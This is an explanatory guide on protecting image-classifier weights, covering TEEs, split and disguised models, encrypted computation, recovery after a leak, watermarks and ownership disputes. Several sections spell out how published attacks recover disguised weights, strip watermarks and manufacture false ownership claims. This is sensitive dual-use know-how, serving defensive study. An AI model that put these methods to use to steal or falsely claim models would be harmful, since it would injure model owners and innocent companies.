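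These rules stop a curious employee, or an intruder who has taken over an ordinary engineer's account, but not someone who controls the service itself. Limits on outgoing traffic add little protection because classifiers are small. Copying a language model of several hundred gigabytes may take long enough for somebody to notice, but the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 fill only about 44 megabytes.

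Published guidance also puts access control first. NIST's 2024 guide to developing generative AI securely recommends giving people only indirect access to weights, and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, recommends gathering copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. The 2025 baseline requirements for AI security from the European standards body ETSI include an inventory of assets and controls on APIs.

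NIST and RAND wrote mainly for developers of large general-purpose models. An owner of a defect detector could reasonably aim for RAND's third level, which covers criminal groups and insiders, and ignore the two above it. ETSI's requirements apply to a wider range of systems but give less guidance on how strong an attacker to plan for. All three documents are more useful for protecting copies on servers than for protecting a file that ships inside an app.

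### Encrypt storage and delivery

Encrypting the stored file protects the weights only until the program decrypts them, as the memory attacks on phone apps showed. But encryption takes little time or memory and doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. The owner should keep the key in a separate service.

Delivery can be stricter if the device has a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The device downloads the encrypted model, and its TEE sends the owner's server a signed report that identifies the software running inside. If the server accepts the report, it sends the key straight into the TEE. Someone who copies the download to an unapproved device gets no key. The device has to connect at least once, but can then work offline.

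### Run the whole classifier inside a TEE

Many phones with Arm processors have a TEE called TrustZone, and some PCs and servers have Intel's SGX. If the whole classifier runs inside a TEE, even a device holder who controls the operating system has only black-box access, seeing just the picture that goes in and the answer that comes out. The calculations stay the same, so the classifier doesn't lose accuracy.

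Running the whole classifier inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows it down. These TEEs generally can't use the GPU, and their protected memory is often no larger than about 128 megabytes. ResNet-18 fits, but ViT-Base, a larger image classifier with 86 million weights, takes up about 344 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran ViT-Base entirely inside Intel's SGX on an older PC, and each picture took 0.78 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a bank login but too long for a camera that checks 30 pictures a second.

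TrustZone and SGX are also not always available. The phone's manufacturer normally decides which programs may run in TrustZone, so a small app developer may not be able to use it. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors.

Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory while it runs, and some data-centre GPUs offer similar protection. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attributes the slow adoption of these protections to limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators. For phones and similar devices, *ASGARD* describes a way to bring the chip's built-in accelerator inside the protected area with almost no loss of speed. This method works below the operating system, so the device's maker would probably have to install it.

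Researchers have broken TEEs several times. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack read protected data from SGX. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD TEEs by attaching equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory. With some of these keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass the server's check and receive the model's key. A TEE is therefore strong protection against someone who controls only the software, but weaker against a skilled attacker who has the hardware. Most studies of split and disguised models exclude attacks on the TEE itself, so their results apply only if the TEE is secure.

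### Splitting a finished model

A split model runs partly inside the TEE and partly on the ordinary processor or GPU. DarkneTZ, an early design from 2020, put the last layers in the TEE because they hold the most information about individual training pictures. DarkneTZ reports that hiding a single layer slowed the classifier by about 3%. Other designs hid the first layers or some in the middle.

The thief can read every layer outside the TEE. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack. Suppose a company fine-tuned a public ten-layer classifier to recognise machine parts and hid the last three layers in the TEE. The thief copies the seven exposed layers and takes the other three from the public model. Because the copied layers contain most of the company's work, the thief can then retrain the combination with only a few hundred pictures, labelled by the company's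 own app.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) tested existing split designs against such attacks in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found them much less safe than people had believed. The best place to split also varied with the model and its data, so a fixed rule such as "hide the last three layers" could work for one classifier and fail for another.

TensorShield is meant to improve the choice of which weights to protect. It ranks tensors, the separate blocks of weights within layers, by multiplying two numbers. The first estimates how much changes to the tensor reduced the loss during training. The second measures how far the tensor's attention, meaning the parts of the picture it responds to, has moved from the public model's. For example, a tensor with a loss contribution of 0.8 and an attention shift of 0.05 would score 0.04, while one with a loss contribution of 0.3 and an attention shift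 of 0.6 would score 0.18 and rank higher. A thief could replace the first tensor fairly well with the public version because its attention has barely moved.

The owner then simulates a theft, using a set of pictures less than 1% the size of the training set, and protects more tensors until the thief's copy is hardly better than one made without any private weights. Sun, Jiang and colleagues report that the method ran 5.85 times faster on average than designs that protect every layer, with almost the same security.

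The choice of tensors to protect is reliable only if the simulated thief resembles the real one. An owner who expects a rival to have 5% of the data should run the simulation with 5%. Some of the critical tensors may stay outside the TEE in disguised form, and they are safe only if the thief can't undo the disguise.

### Separating the private part before training

Zhang, Gong and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The owner leaves a public model unchanged, attaches small private pieces to it and trains only those. On the device, the public part runs on the GPU and the private pieces run in the TEE. A thief who copies the exposed layers gets only the public model, which anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues report the same protection as running the whole model in the TEE, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier split designs.

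The data passing between the two parts also needs protection. A thief who recorded enough inputs and outputs of a private piece could train a copy of it or even calculate its weights. The TEE adds a random number to each value before sending it to the GPU. Suppose the value is 5, the public weight is 3 and the random number is 40. The GPU receives 45 and returns 135. The TEE, which has already calculated 3 × 40 = 120, subtracts 120 from 135 to get the correct answer, 15.

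The TEE must use each random number only once. If it adds the same number to two values and sends out the results as 45 and 47, the thief learns that the original values differ by 2. Preparing the numbers in advance saves time but tempts designers to reuse them. The 2026 study of precomputed noise describes weaknesses in language-model systems that work this way.

Separation suits an owner who is about to train a new version, because using it on a finished classifier would mean training that classifier again. The data also cross the TEE boundary at many layers, which takes time. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the crossings for large models by keeping only the most theft-sensitive private pieces in the TEE.

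### Why scaling and shuffling don't hide weights

Many designs give the GPU all the weights in disguised form, and the TEE converts the GPU's output back into the correct result. The simplest disguises multiply each column of weights by a secret number and shuffle the columns, since the TEE can undo both with very little computation.

For example, an owner might train the private column (3.1, 3.9) from the public column (3, 4). If the secret number is 2, the GPU receives the disguised column (6.2, 7.8). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns 14, and the TEE halves that to get 7. The disguised column is twice as long as the private column but points in the same direction.

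The thief compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

The similarity between the disguised column (6.2, 7.8) and the public column (3, 4) is 0.9996, compared with 0.03 for another public column, (4, −3). Shuffling therefore doesn't hide which column is which. If the thief shrinks the disguised column to the public column's length, the result is (3.11, 3.91), which is almost the private weights.

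Wang, Dong and colleagues used this method against five published disguises and restored the correct order of at least 99.98% of the columns in three image classifiers. They then corrected the lengths with a little training on pictures labelled by the victim model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the resulting copies of ViT-Base were 87% to 90% accurate, compared with 93% for a copy made from the undisguised weights and 44% for one made without any private weights.

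The attack requires the public model that the owner started from. The researchers note that simple disguises may still work for a classifier trained from scratch. Few owners train from scratch, though, and those who do should make sure that no similar earlier version is public.

### ArrowCloak and the two attacks of 2026

*Game of Arrows* proposed ArrowCloak to fix this weakness. ArrowCloak also adds a mask to each column. All the masks in a layer are multiples of one secret column, so the TEE can remove their effect with little computation. The thief's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 55%. ViT-Base took 0.32 seconds per picture with ArrowCloak, compared with 0.78 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE.

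In August, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this design by exploiting the shared mask, as described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. For example, two private columns might be (3.1, 3.9, 0.2) and (4.1, −2.9, 0.5), with a mask that changes only the third number. After masking, the GPU might see (3.1, 3.9, 20.2) and (4.1, −2.9, −34.5). Comparing these directly with the public columns no longer works well, but the third number is suspiciously large in every masked column, so the thief ignores it and compares the first two. A real mask can point in any direction, but a standard calculation finds that direction because the mask dominates the whole layer.

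The thief can't recover the private weights along the masked direction and fills in the public model's values instead. The copy loses little accuracy when a column has 768 numbers and the mask hides only one direction. The copy of ViT-Base was 90.78% accurate on CIFAR-100, against 92.37% for the original, and the two gave the same label for 94.39% of the test pictures. The attack also recovered a network that outlines regions in medical images, with 98.35% agreement. The attack used no queries and no training pictures.

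ArrowCloak's designers gave a mathematical argument for its security, linking the disguise to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to solve. For the argument to work, they needed to prove that anyone who can undo the disguise can also solve Learning with Errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote the disguise as an equation that resembles the problem.

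Using more mask directions improves protection but gives the TEE much more arithmetic to do. On the language model BERT, the copy still agreed with the original 95.53% of the time with 64 directions. With 512 directions, agreement fell to 48.05%, about chance for a task with two possible answers, but the TEE would have to do as much arithmetic as if it ran the protected multiplications itself.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes one method for attacking several disguises. When a system regularly changes its secret numbers, the attacker records at least four disguised versions of the same weights, lines up their columns and separates the changing masks from the constant weights. Changing the secrets more often can therefore make theft easier. Nine of the study's ten tests used language models.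 The tenth used ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, and the table lists it beside the 2025 results for the same task.

| What the thief can see | Thief's accuracy, 2025 attack | Thief's accuracy, September 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| The real weights | 92.76% | 90.44% |
| Weights disguised by older methods | 86.77% to 89.89% | 89.44% to 90.36% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 55.23% | 89.82% |
| Weights disguised by the September repair | Not tested | 53.40% |
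| No private weights | 44.08% | 68.44% |

In the last row, both thieves started from a public ViT-Base and had about 1% as much data as the owner, yet one reached 44% and the other 68%. The second set of researchers evidently trained their copy better. A disguise can therefore look good or bad in such studies depending on how hard the researchers tried to train a copy without the weights.

The repair mixes columns with one another, and also mixes rows. The thief's 53.40% accuracy against it overstates the protection, because a sensible thief would discard the disguised weights and reach 68.44% from the public model. The study's average for the repair matches that of a thief without the weights, but that average is also misleading, because it combines cases where the disguised weights lowered the thief's accuracy with cases where they raised it. On one language task, they raised it from 51%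 to 67%. The researchers tested the repair only against the attack they had designed it to stop, and they don't claim that it is secure in general.

### Heavier disguises

Mao and colleagues disguise the whole network, including the steps between layers, by multiplying the weights on both sides by random matrices. The TEE handles only the input and the final answer, so data cross its boundary just twice per picture. The disguised classifier takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected one, but runs eight to nine times faster than one entirely inside the TEE. The researchers offer a proof that an attacker can learn nothing about the original weights from the disguised model. Neither of the 2026 attacks tested this design. After ArrowCloak, an owner should have a cryptographer check the proof before relying on it.

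*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents a way to disguise convolution filters. Suppose a filter has the weight 5. The owner rewrites it as 2 + 0.5 × 6 and gives the GPU the numbers 2 and 6, along with a decoy, 9. Only the TEE holds the factor 0.5 and the record of which numbers are decoys, so only it can combine the GPU's results correctly. The method also shuffles the filters and their colour or feature channels.

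One reason for caution is that the efficient version subtracts the same amount from every filter in a layer. Weights of 5 and 8 in two filters might reach the GPU as 2 and 5, which still differ by 3. This resembles the shared mask that undid ArrowCloak, although nobody has yet shown that the same attack works here. The paper also says that the method reduces overhead by 16%, but an owner should disregard that number because a note beside it says to replace it with the actual value.

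Protections still trade speed against security. *LoRO* (2025), a disguise for language models, made them only 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times for running them entirely in a TEE, but the September attack broke it. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues likewise conclude that existing disguises for language models are either slow or insecure. If an image classifier is small enough to fit in the TEE, running all of it there is safer. A light disguise is better than a readable file, but the owner should expect it only to delay an attacker.

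### Compute on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. A toy version, with no real security, encrypts a number n as 2ⁿ, so the weights 3 and 4 become 8 and 16. To multiply the weights by the pixel values 2 and 1 and add the results, the computer calculates 8² × 16¹ = 1,024. This is 2¹⁰, the encrypted form of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. With a secure scheme, the device could do this without learning the weights or the answer.

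Decrypting the answer then requires the key. If the key is on the phone, whoever has the phone can also use it to decrypt the weights. If the key stays on the owner's server, the phone needs a connection for every picture, and the owner could have just run the classifier on that server. Multi-party computation instead splits each weight into random-looking shares held by different computers. This protects the weights only if the computers' operators don't combine their shares.

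Both methods protect the weights even from someone who controls the device's hardware and operating system. Neither prevents a customer from training a surrogate on the answers. The calculations are also far slower than ordinary ones, and networks often need simpler steps between layers, which can reduce accuracy. Sun, Jiang and colleagues say researchers have turned to TEEs mainly because they are more efficient. Encrypted computation makes sense mainly when two organisations need to work together and neither may see the other's data or model.

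### Testing each protection

Before choosing a protection, the owner should check that working software for it exists. Nayan and colleagues list five on-device defences that use a trusted execution environment (TEE). Two had no public code, and the researchers couldn't get a third to run.

The testers should know exactly how the protection works, because a thief may find out too. They need an ordinary customer's device, the public parent model and enough time to adapt known attacks.

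| Protection | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | Search every app package and web page for model files | A customer can download one |
| Few readers | Ask an engineer without approval to copy the release file | The copy succeeds, or nobody receives an alert |
| Encrypted storage | Unpack the app, and restore a backup without the key | The model loads |
| Key delivery to a TEE | Request the key from an altered program | The server sends it |
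| Whole model in a TEE | Take control of a test phone's operating system and search ordinary memory for known weights | The search finds them |
| Split or disguised model | Train one copy using the exposed weights and another from the public model alone | The first copy is clearly more accurate |
| Encrypted computation | Try to decrypt the weights with everything stored on the device | The weights become readable |

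For a split or disguised model, the testers need to train both copies on the same pictures and with the same effort, because a weak second copy would make the protection look worse than it is. They should also compare how well adversarial examples made on each copy transfer to the original, since a split can hide enough to lower a copy's accuracy and still expose useful gradients.

### A plant app, a bank and a hospital

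A plant-identification app has to work on trails without a signal, so its weight file must be on the phone. Suppose the developer fine-tuned a public classifier on photos that anyone could collect. Hardly anyone would gain by fooling it, and the training photos show leaves and flowers, so they contain little private information. The developer can encrypt the file, which stops people who unpack apps in bulk, and remove leftover checkpoints from the package. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would make little sense for this model. If the developer also has a large private collection of rare orchid photos, a second classifier trained on them could stay on the server and answer when the phone has a connection. The developer can test the protections by unpacking each release and trying to load the model.

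A bank's face check is a more attractive target, because fooling it once can open an account. Customers already need a connection to use the bank, so the bank gains little by putting the classifier on their phones. Running it on a server keeps the weights and the decision threshold out of reach and lets the bank limit repeated attempts, but the bank then has to protect the face pictures that customers send. For ordinary logins, it could instead use the phone's built-in face recognition and have no weight file to guard.

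If the bank has to check faces on the phone, it should run the whole classifier in the TEE and measure the delay on the oldest phone it supports. Lightly disguising the weights would be a poor substitute, given the 2026 results. In either case, the bank should test the classifier against evasion as if the weights had already leaked, and consider adversarial training.

The hospital's classifier runs on a server and sorts scans for its own doctors. The main worry is that the weights could reveal whose scans were in the training set. The hospital should first delete the copies it doesn't need, such as old checkpoints, and then restrict who can read the rest. If it rents the server, it should ask for a GPU it doesn't share with other customers and a TEE that covers both the virtual machine and the GPU. The TEE would keep the hosting company's staff from reading the weights in memory. The hospital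 should time the classifier in the TEE on its own scans, because the measurements above come from phones and PCs.

To test the access rules, the hospital can have an engineer who lacks permission try to copy the file. If the rules work, the attempt will fail and trigger an alert. The hospital should also have someone restore last year's backup and check whether it contains a readable copy from before the rules existed. If the training set includes patients with a rare condition, limiting who can read the file may not be enough, and the hospital should consider using differential privacy when it next trains the classifier.

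## Responding after the file has leaked

An owner can't recall a stolen file. Revoking keys and closing accounts may stop further copying from the owner's systems, but someone who already has a readable copy can run it offline, study it for years and pass it on without sending the owner any queries.

Replacing the stolen classifier may reduce evasion, because adversarial examples made with the stolen file harm the owner only if they also fool the new one. The thief can still use or sell the old classifier and learn whatever its weights reveal about the training images.

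### What to decide first

The owner needs to know which version leaked. If a copy has turned up, engineers can compare its hash with those of past releases. If no hash matches, they can run a few hundred pictures through the copy and each stored release and see which release's scores are closest to the copy's. If only one contractor received that version, this points to that contractor as the source of the leak. If the only evidence is a suspicious login, the owner should assume that the thief took every model the account could read.

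The owner should save the access logs before they expire, then revoke every password, decryption key and licence the thief could have used. This has to happen before a replacement goes into service, or the thief may steal the replacement too.

The owner next judges how serious each of the four losses is for the leaked file. The developer of the plant app might reasonably do nothing more. The hospital's main concern is its patients' privacy, which a new classifier can't restore. The bank has the strongest reason to replace its model quickly.

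Training a replacement takes time, and until it is ready the bank must either keep running a classifier that the thief can study or shut down the service. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, suggest training spare versions in advance. The spares need separate storage, since a thief who finds them in the same registry as the deployed model will get them too.

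### Why a new random seed isn't enough

The simplest replacement is the same network retrained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Almost every number in the file changes, but the new network learns from the same examples and tends to make similar mistakes.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) measured how much a new seed helps. The paper studied Magika, which Gmail uses to identify an attachment's type so that the right malware scanner can check it. Magika is not an image classifier, but the situation resembles a leak because Google had published the weights Gmail was using.

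An attacker with Magika's weights could fool it at least 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. Changes made using one model worked 35% of the time on another model trained with a different seed. An attacker who trains enough models with different seeds, and looks for changes that fool all of them, can do nearly as well as one who has the target's weights.

Other simple changes had the same weakness. Changing the architecture made attacks transfer less often, but an attacker could train models with many architectures. Google could also have made the new model read slightly different parts of each file. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 models on randomly chosen parts still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

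The defence that worked best uses one round of the AES cipher to scramble the input with a secret key before it reaches the model. The model learns to classify scrambled files, and an attacker without the key can't train a close imitation. Even with 512 substitute models, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google now uses this defence in Gmail.

The same result may not hold for an image classifier, because scrambling would probably destroy the patterns of neighbouring pixels that convolution filters detect. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method suits harder tasks. Scrambling also fails if the thief gets the key, which a phone app would have to contain.

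### How Neo separates one version from the next

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes Neo, the most detailed proposal for image classifiers. Neo makes each new version of the classifier deliberately different from the last, then uses the leaked versions to recognise attacks built with them.

To make a version, the owner adds unrelated pictures to the training set. A classifier of animals and vehicles might learn to label stop signs as "cat" in one version and another kind of traffic sign as "cat" in the next. Neo gets these hidden pictures from an image generator and uses a different group for each label. Customers never send such pictures, so accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes. The largest drop across four tasks was 0.7 percentage points (reported as 0.6 in the paper). But training on the hidden pictures changes how the classifier responds to unusual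 inputs, including adversarial examples.

Training the next version differently isn't enough by itself. Without Neo's filter, an average of 86.6% of attacks built using a leaked version also fooled the next one.

The filter relies on the fact that an attacker who optimizes a picture on the leaked version usually fits it to that version too closely. The picture may still fool the new version, but less convincingly. For each incoming picture x, the filter takes the label y that the new version gives and calculates

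Δ = largest value of [L(new version, x, y) − L(leaked version, x, y)] over all leaked versions

L is the usual loss, −ln(p), for the label y. In this invented example, one version has leaked.

| Picture | p in the new version | p in the leaked version | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial example made on the leaked version | 0.30 | 0.999 | 1.20 |

The filter rejects any picture whose Δ exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold by measuring Δ on ordinary pictures and deciding what share of them the filter may wrongly reject. When that share was 5%, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks after a single leak.

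### Seven to ten breaches, under certain conditions

If several versions have leaked, an attacker can look for a picture that fools all of them, though such a picture is less closely fitted to each one. On CIFAR-10, the average Δ of one kind of attack fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, when the filter caught only 81% of attacks.

Shan and colleagues count a breach as recoverable if attacks built using the leaked versions fool the next version at most 20% of the time. By this measure, Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 breaches, depending on the task and attack.

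The researchers compared Neo with methods for training ensembles, which are groups of models designed so that an attack on one doesn't work on the others, and adapted these methods to release one model at a time. According to the paper's introduction, the adapted ensembles recovered from fewer than one breach, but the detailed results range from 0.1 to 1.8 breaches, which is still far fewer than Neo.

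The researchers also tried seven attacks designed to get around Neo. Some made adversarial examples that fitted the leaked versions less closely, but these usually no longer fooled the new version either. Altering the leaked versions first worked better. In one test, the attacker set 30% of the weights to zero, retrained the network on a small set of pictures and attacked the result. In another, the attacker tried to make the leaked versions forget the hidden pictures, then trained in new ones. Neo's worst result was 5.4 recoverable breaches, on CIFAR-10.

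These numbers may be less reassuring to a bank. An attack that works one time in five is a serious problem if a single success opens an account. Wrongly rejecting 5% of pictures would also inconvenience one legitimate customer in twenty. With no wrong rejections, Neo still withstood at least 4.1 breaches, which may be the more useful figure for such a service.

The results also depend on several assumptions:

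- The owner notices each leak. A filter can't check pictures against a leaked version that the owner believes is safe.
- The attacker can send only a limited number of queries to the new version and has no more than 10% of the training data.
- Nobody can easily get a similar model elsewhere. This is doubtful for an owner who fine-tuned a public classifier, since an attacker could make adversarial examples on the public parent, and the filter doesn't look for those.

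Neo suits a classifier on a server much better than one on a phone. A phone app would give every customer the new version and its filter on the day of release, so each update would amount to another breach. The filter also has to run every leaked version on every picture. After seven breaches, classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. Because the old versions stay on the server, someone who breaks in for the first time gets all of them.

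### Choosing the hidden pictures

Neo chooses its hidden pictures at random. Ding and colleagues, from the same university, instead choose them by training 50 candidate versions, attacking each with adversarial examples made on all the leaked versions, and releasing the one that resists best.

On CIFAR-10, attacks made on seven leaked versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time without Neo's filter and 22.5% with it, so the filter provided most of the protection by that stage. The combined defense still slightly missed Neo's 20% standard, but the comparison is rough because the two studies set up their attacks differently.

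Training 50 candidates takes about 50 times as much computing as training one model, so Ding and colleagues couldn't test the method on ImageNet. The owner of a small classifier could still use it, since one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 29 minutes for all 50 candidates together.

Nobody appears to have published an attack aimed specifically at Neo. This is only weak evidence that Neo is secure, because few companies seem to use it and researchers have had little reason to attack it. ArrowCloak also looked safe until other researchers attacked it.

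The owner should test any replacement classifier before releasing it. The test should start by making adversarial examples on all the leaked versions together and counting how many fool the replacement. The owner should then repeat the attack using only public models. If both attacks succeed equally often, the leaked files no longer give an attacker much advantage. If the leaked files still help, the owner may need adversarial training, new training pictures or a second check that doesn't depend on the classifier.

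### Recognising a stolen copy

If a rival launches a suspiciously similar product and the owner can get its weight file, the simplest test is to compare the weights. Two networks trained separately won't share millions of weights, so an unchanged copy is easy to recognise. But if both companies fine-tuned the same public model, matching layers could come from that model, so the owner has to compare the layers it trained itself.

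A watermark can help if the thief has altered the file. Some watermarks are in the parameters. For example, the owner might choose 128 secret weighted sums of the weights and train the network so that the signs of the sums match a secret pattern. Checking this kind of mark requires access to the model's internals (*Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, 2025). A rival who runs the classifier on a server won't provide that voluntarily.

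With trigger images, the owner can test whether a rival's classifier was copied by looking only at the labels it gives. The owner trains the original classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures, such as abstract paintings labelled "truck" or "frog". If the rival's classifier gives the same wrong labels, it probably came from the owner's.

A fingerprint works in a similar way but doesn't require any change to training. The owner looks for adversarial examples that fool the original and copies of it, but not independently trained models. So an owner who never added a watermark can still make a fingerprint, though it will be less convincing if made after the rival's product appeared.

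### How often an innocent model matches

Suppose the owner has 100 trigger images and a classifier with ten labels. If an unrelated classifier chooses labels at random for these strange pictures, it has a 10% chance of matching each one. The chance of at least k matches is

P = Σ C(100, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, for j from k to 100

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures out of 100. With a threshold of 20 matches, P is about 0.2%, or one in 500. An owner who tests 1,000 unrelated products would accuse about two of them by mistake. Raising the threshold to 30 lowers the chance to about one in 41 million.

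Real classifiers don't choose labels at random, and separately trained models often make the same mistakes. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained independent CIFAR-10 models and tested them against a fingerprint. The highest match rate was 28%. The formula puts the chance of at least 28 matches at about one in three million, so it understates the risk. The owner should test the trigger images on several independently trained models instead of relying on the formula.

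A higher threshold also raises the chance of missing a real copy. In the same study, fine-tuned copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier matched as few as 48% of one method's trigger images.

### Removing a watermark

A thief can try to remove the watermark. Fine-tuning may overwrite it, and pruning may delete the weights that respond to the trigger. A more precise method is to search for an input pattern that produces the marked label, then train the classifier to ignore that pattern. The thief doesn't need the owner's exact trigger, because a network that has learned one pattern usually responds to similar ones.

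In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make the network respond only to the exact trigger by also training it on correctly labelled inputs that nearly match the trigger. Their watermark survived six recent removal attacks, but they note that earlier systematic tests found no trigger-based watermark that resists every attack.

*ComMark* (2025) reports that its watermark holds up well against simpler removal methods. On CIFAR-10, the mark still worked on 98.1% of trigger images after fine-tuning and on more than 95% after 90% pruning. It lasted until the weights had only 2-bit precision. None of these three attacks involves reconstructing the trigger, so an owner choosing a watermark should also check how it performs against an attack that does.

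Swapping neurons or rescaling their weights can leave the classifier's answers unchanged, but it may disturb a mark in the parameters that depends on particular positions in the file. Liu and colleagues exclude parameter marks from their comparison because earlier work had found that such marks don't withstand removal.

### Marks that survive copying through the API

A rival who trained a surrogate on the API's answers doesn't need the owner's file. The surrogate has its own weights, so a watermark in the original's parameters doesn't carry over. Ordinary trigger watermarks are often lost too, because the rival sends the API normal pictures, so the surrogate is never trained on the trigger images, such as abstract paintings.

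Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed the *DeepTracer* watermark to carry over when a rival copies a classifier's ordinary behaviour. The owner makes each trigger image by shrinking four normal pictures, each from a different class, and joining them together. The image is then labelled with the class that an unmarked classifier rates least likely. An extra term in the training loss makes the network's internal representations of the trigger images and of normal pictures from that class more similar. As a result, a rival who copies the classifier's behaviour on normal pictures tends to copy the mark as well.

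Finally, the owner trains a trial surrogate and an unmarked classifier and keeps only the trigger images that work on the surrogate but not on the unmarked classifier. Yang and colleagues treat a match of more than 20% as evidence of copying.

In one test of the DeepTracer marking method, the Knockoff Nets attack copied a CIFAR-100 classifier from labels alone. The copy gave the marked label to 100% of DeepTracer's trigger images, compared with at most 7% for nine other marking methods. DeepTracer's lowest rate in the main tests was 31.5%, for a copy that was only 14% accurate.

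Unmarked classifiers matched none of the trigger images, partly because the researchers had already discarded the images that an unmarked classifier matched. A rival's independent model might match some of those that remained. The marked CIFAR-100 classifier was also only 51% accurate, so the results may not carry over to a good commercial model.

The table compares the tests. It assumes that the owner prepared any mark before the theft.

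| Test | What the owner needs | Copied weight file | Surrogate trained through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The suspect's file | Reliable if the thief changed little | Doesn't work |
| Mark in the parameters | The suspect's file | Works unless the thief removes the mark | Doesn't work |
| Ordinary trigger images | The suspect's answers | Works unless the thief removes the mark | Often fails |
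| DeepTracer | The suspect's answers | Matched 100% on the unaltered original | Passed the 20% threshold in the main tests |
| Fingerprint | The suspect's answers | Usually works on an unaltered copy | Depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the original |

A supplier with several customers can also put a different mark in each customer's copy. If a copy appears online, the mark shows which customer's copy leaked, but not who took it.

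### False claims of ownership

A dishonest accuser can also use an ownership test against an innocent company. Liu and colleagues showed how to do this without seeing the company's model.

The accuser trains a classifier for the same task, plus a few extra models, and makes adversarial examples that all of them mislabel. They register these pictures with a trusted timestamp and call them trigger images. Another company later releases its own classifier, which mislabels many of the same pictures. The shared wrong labels look like proof of theft to a judge, and the accuser's timestamp predates the other company's product.

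The researchers tested this against six ownership schemes. It always succeeded when the judge set the threshold halfway between the typical match of an independent model and that of a real copy, but a much stricter threshold stopped some claims. The researchers also made 100 trigger images for a face-analysis task, and Amazon's Rekognition service gave the claimed label to about 68 of them. Making the images took about ten minutes once the accuser's models were ready.

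A judge can guard against this by training several independent classifiers and running the trigger images on them. If those classifiers also match, the images are not evidence of theft. The judge could also choose the trigger images, but for a watermark the judge has to do so before the owner releases the model.

Adversarial training partly protects an innocent company. In one test, it reduced the false match from 94.3% to 32.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. A 32.5% match would still have passed the 29% halfway threshold of one of the six schemes.

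Besides trigger images, the owner should keep a timestamped hash of the weight file, training records and the log entry that shows the copying, all of which are harder to dispute. These records can also protect the owner against someone else's false claim to the model.

### What the law can add

Legal action works best against a known company that is selling the copy. In the United States and the European Union, the owner of a trade secret can sue over its theft, but only if they took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Access controls and encryption help prove that they did. An owner who shipped a readable file in a public app will find that harder to prove.

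Copyright is less certain, because a computer calculates the weights and many countries protect only human creative work. A contract may be simpler to enforce if the leak came from a customer or contractor who had promised not to copy the file. A court may also order the suspect to hand over its weights, which makes it possible to compare them directly with the leaked file.

If the copy appears on a public hosting site, the owner can ask the site to remove it. Removal limits casual downloads but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

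Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Whether the theft of a weight file counts as such a breach depends on how much someone could learn from the file about individual people. The hospital should get legal advice on the first day, because the deadline may pass before it finishes testing what the weights reveal.
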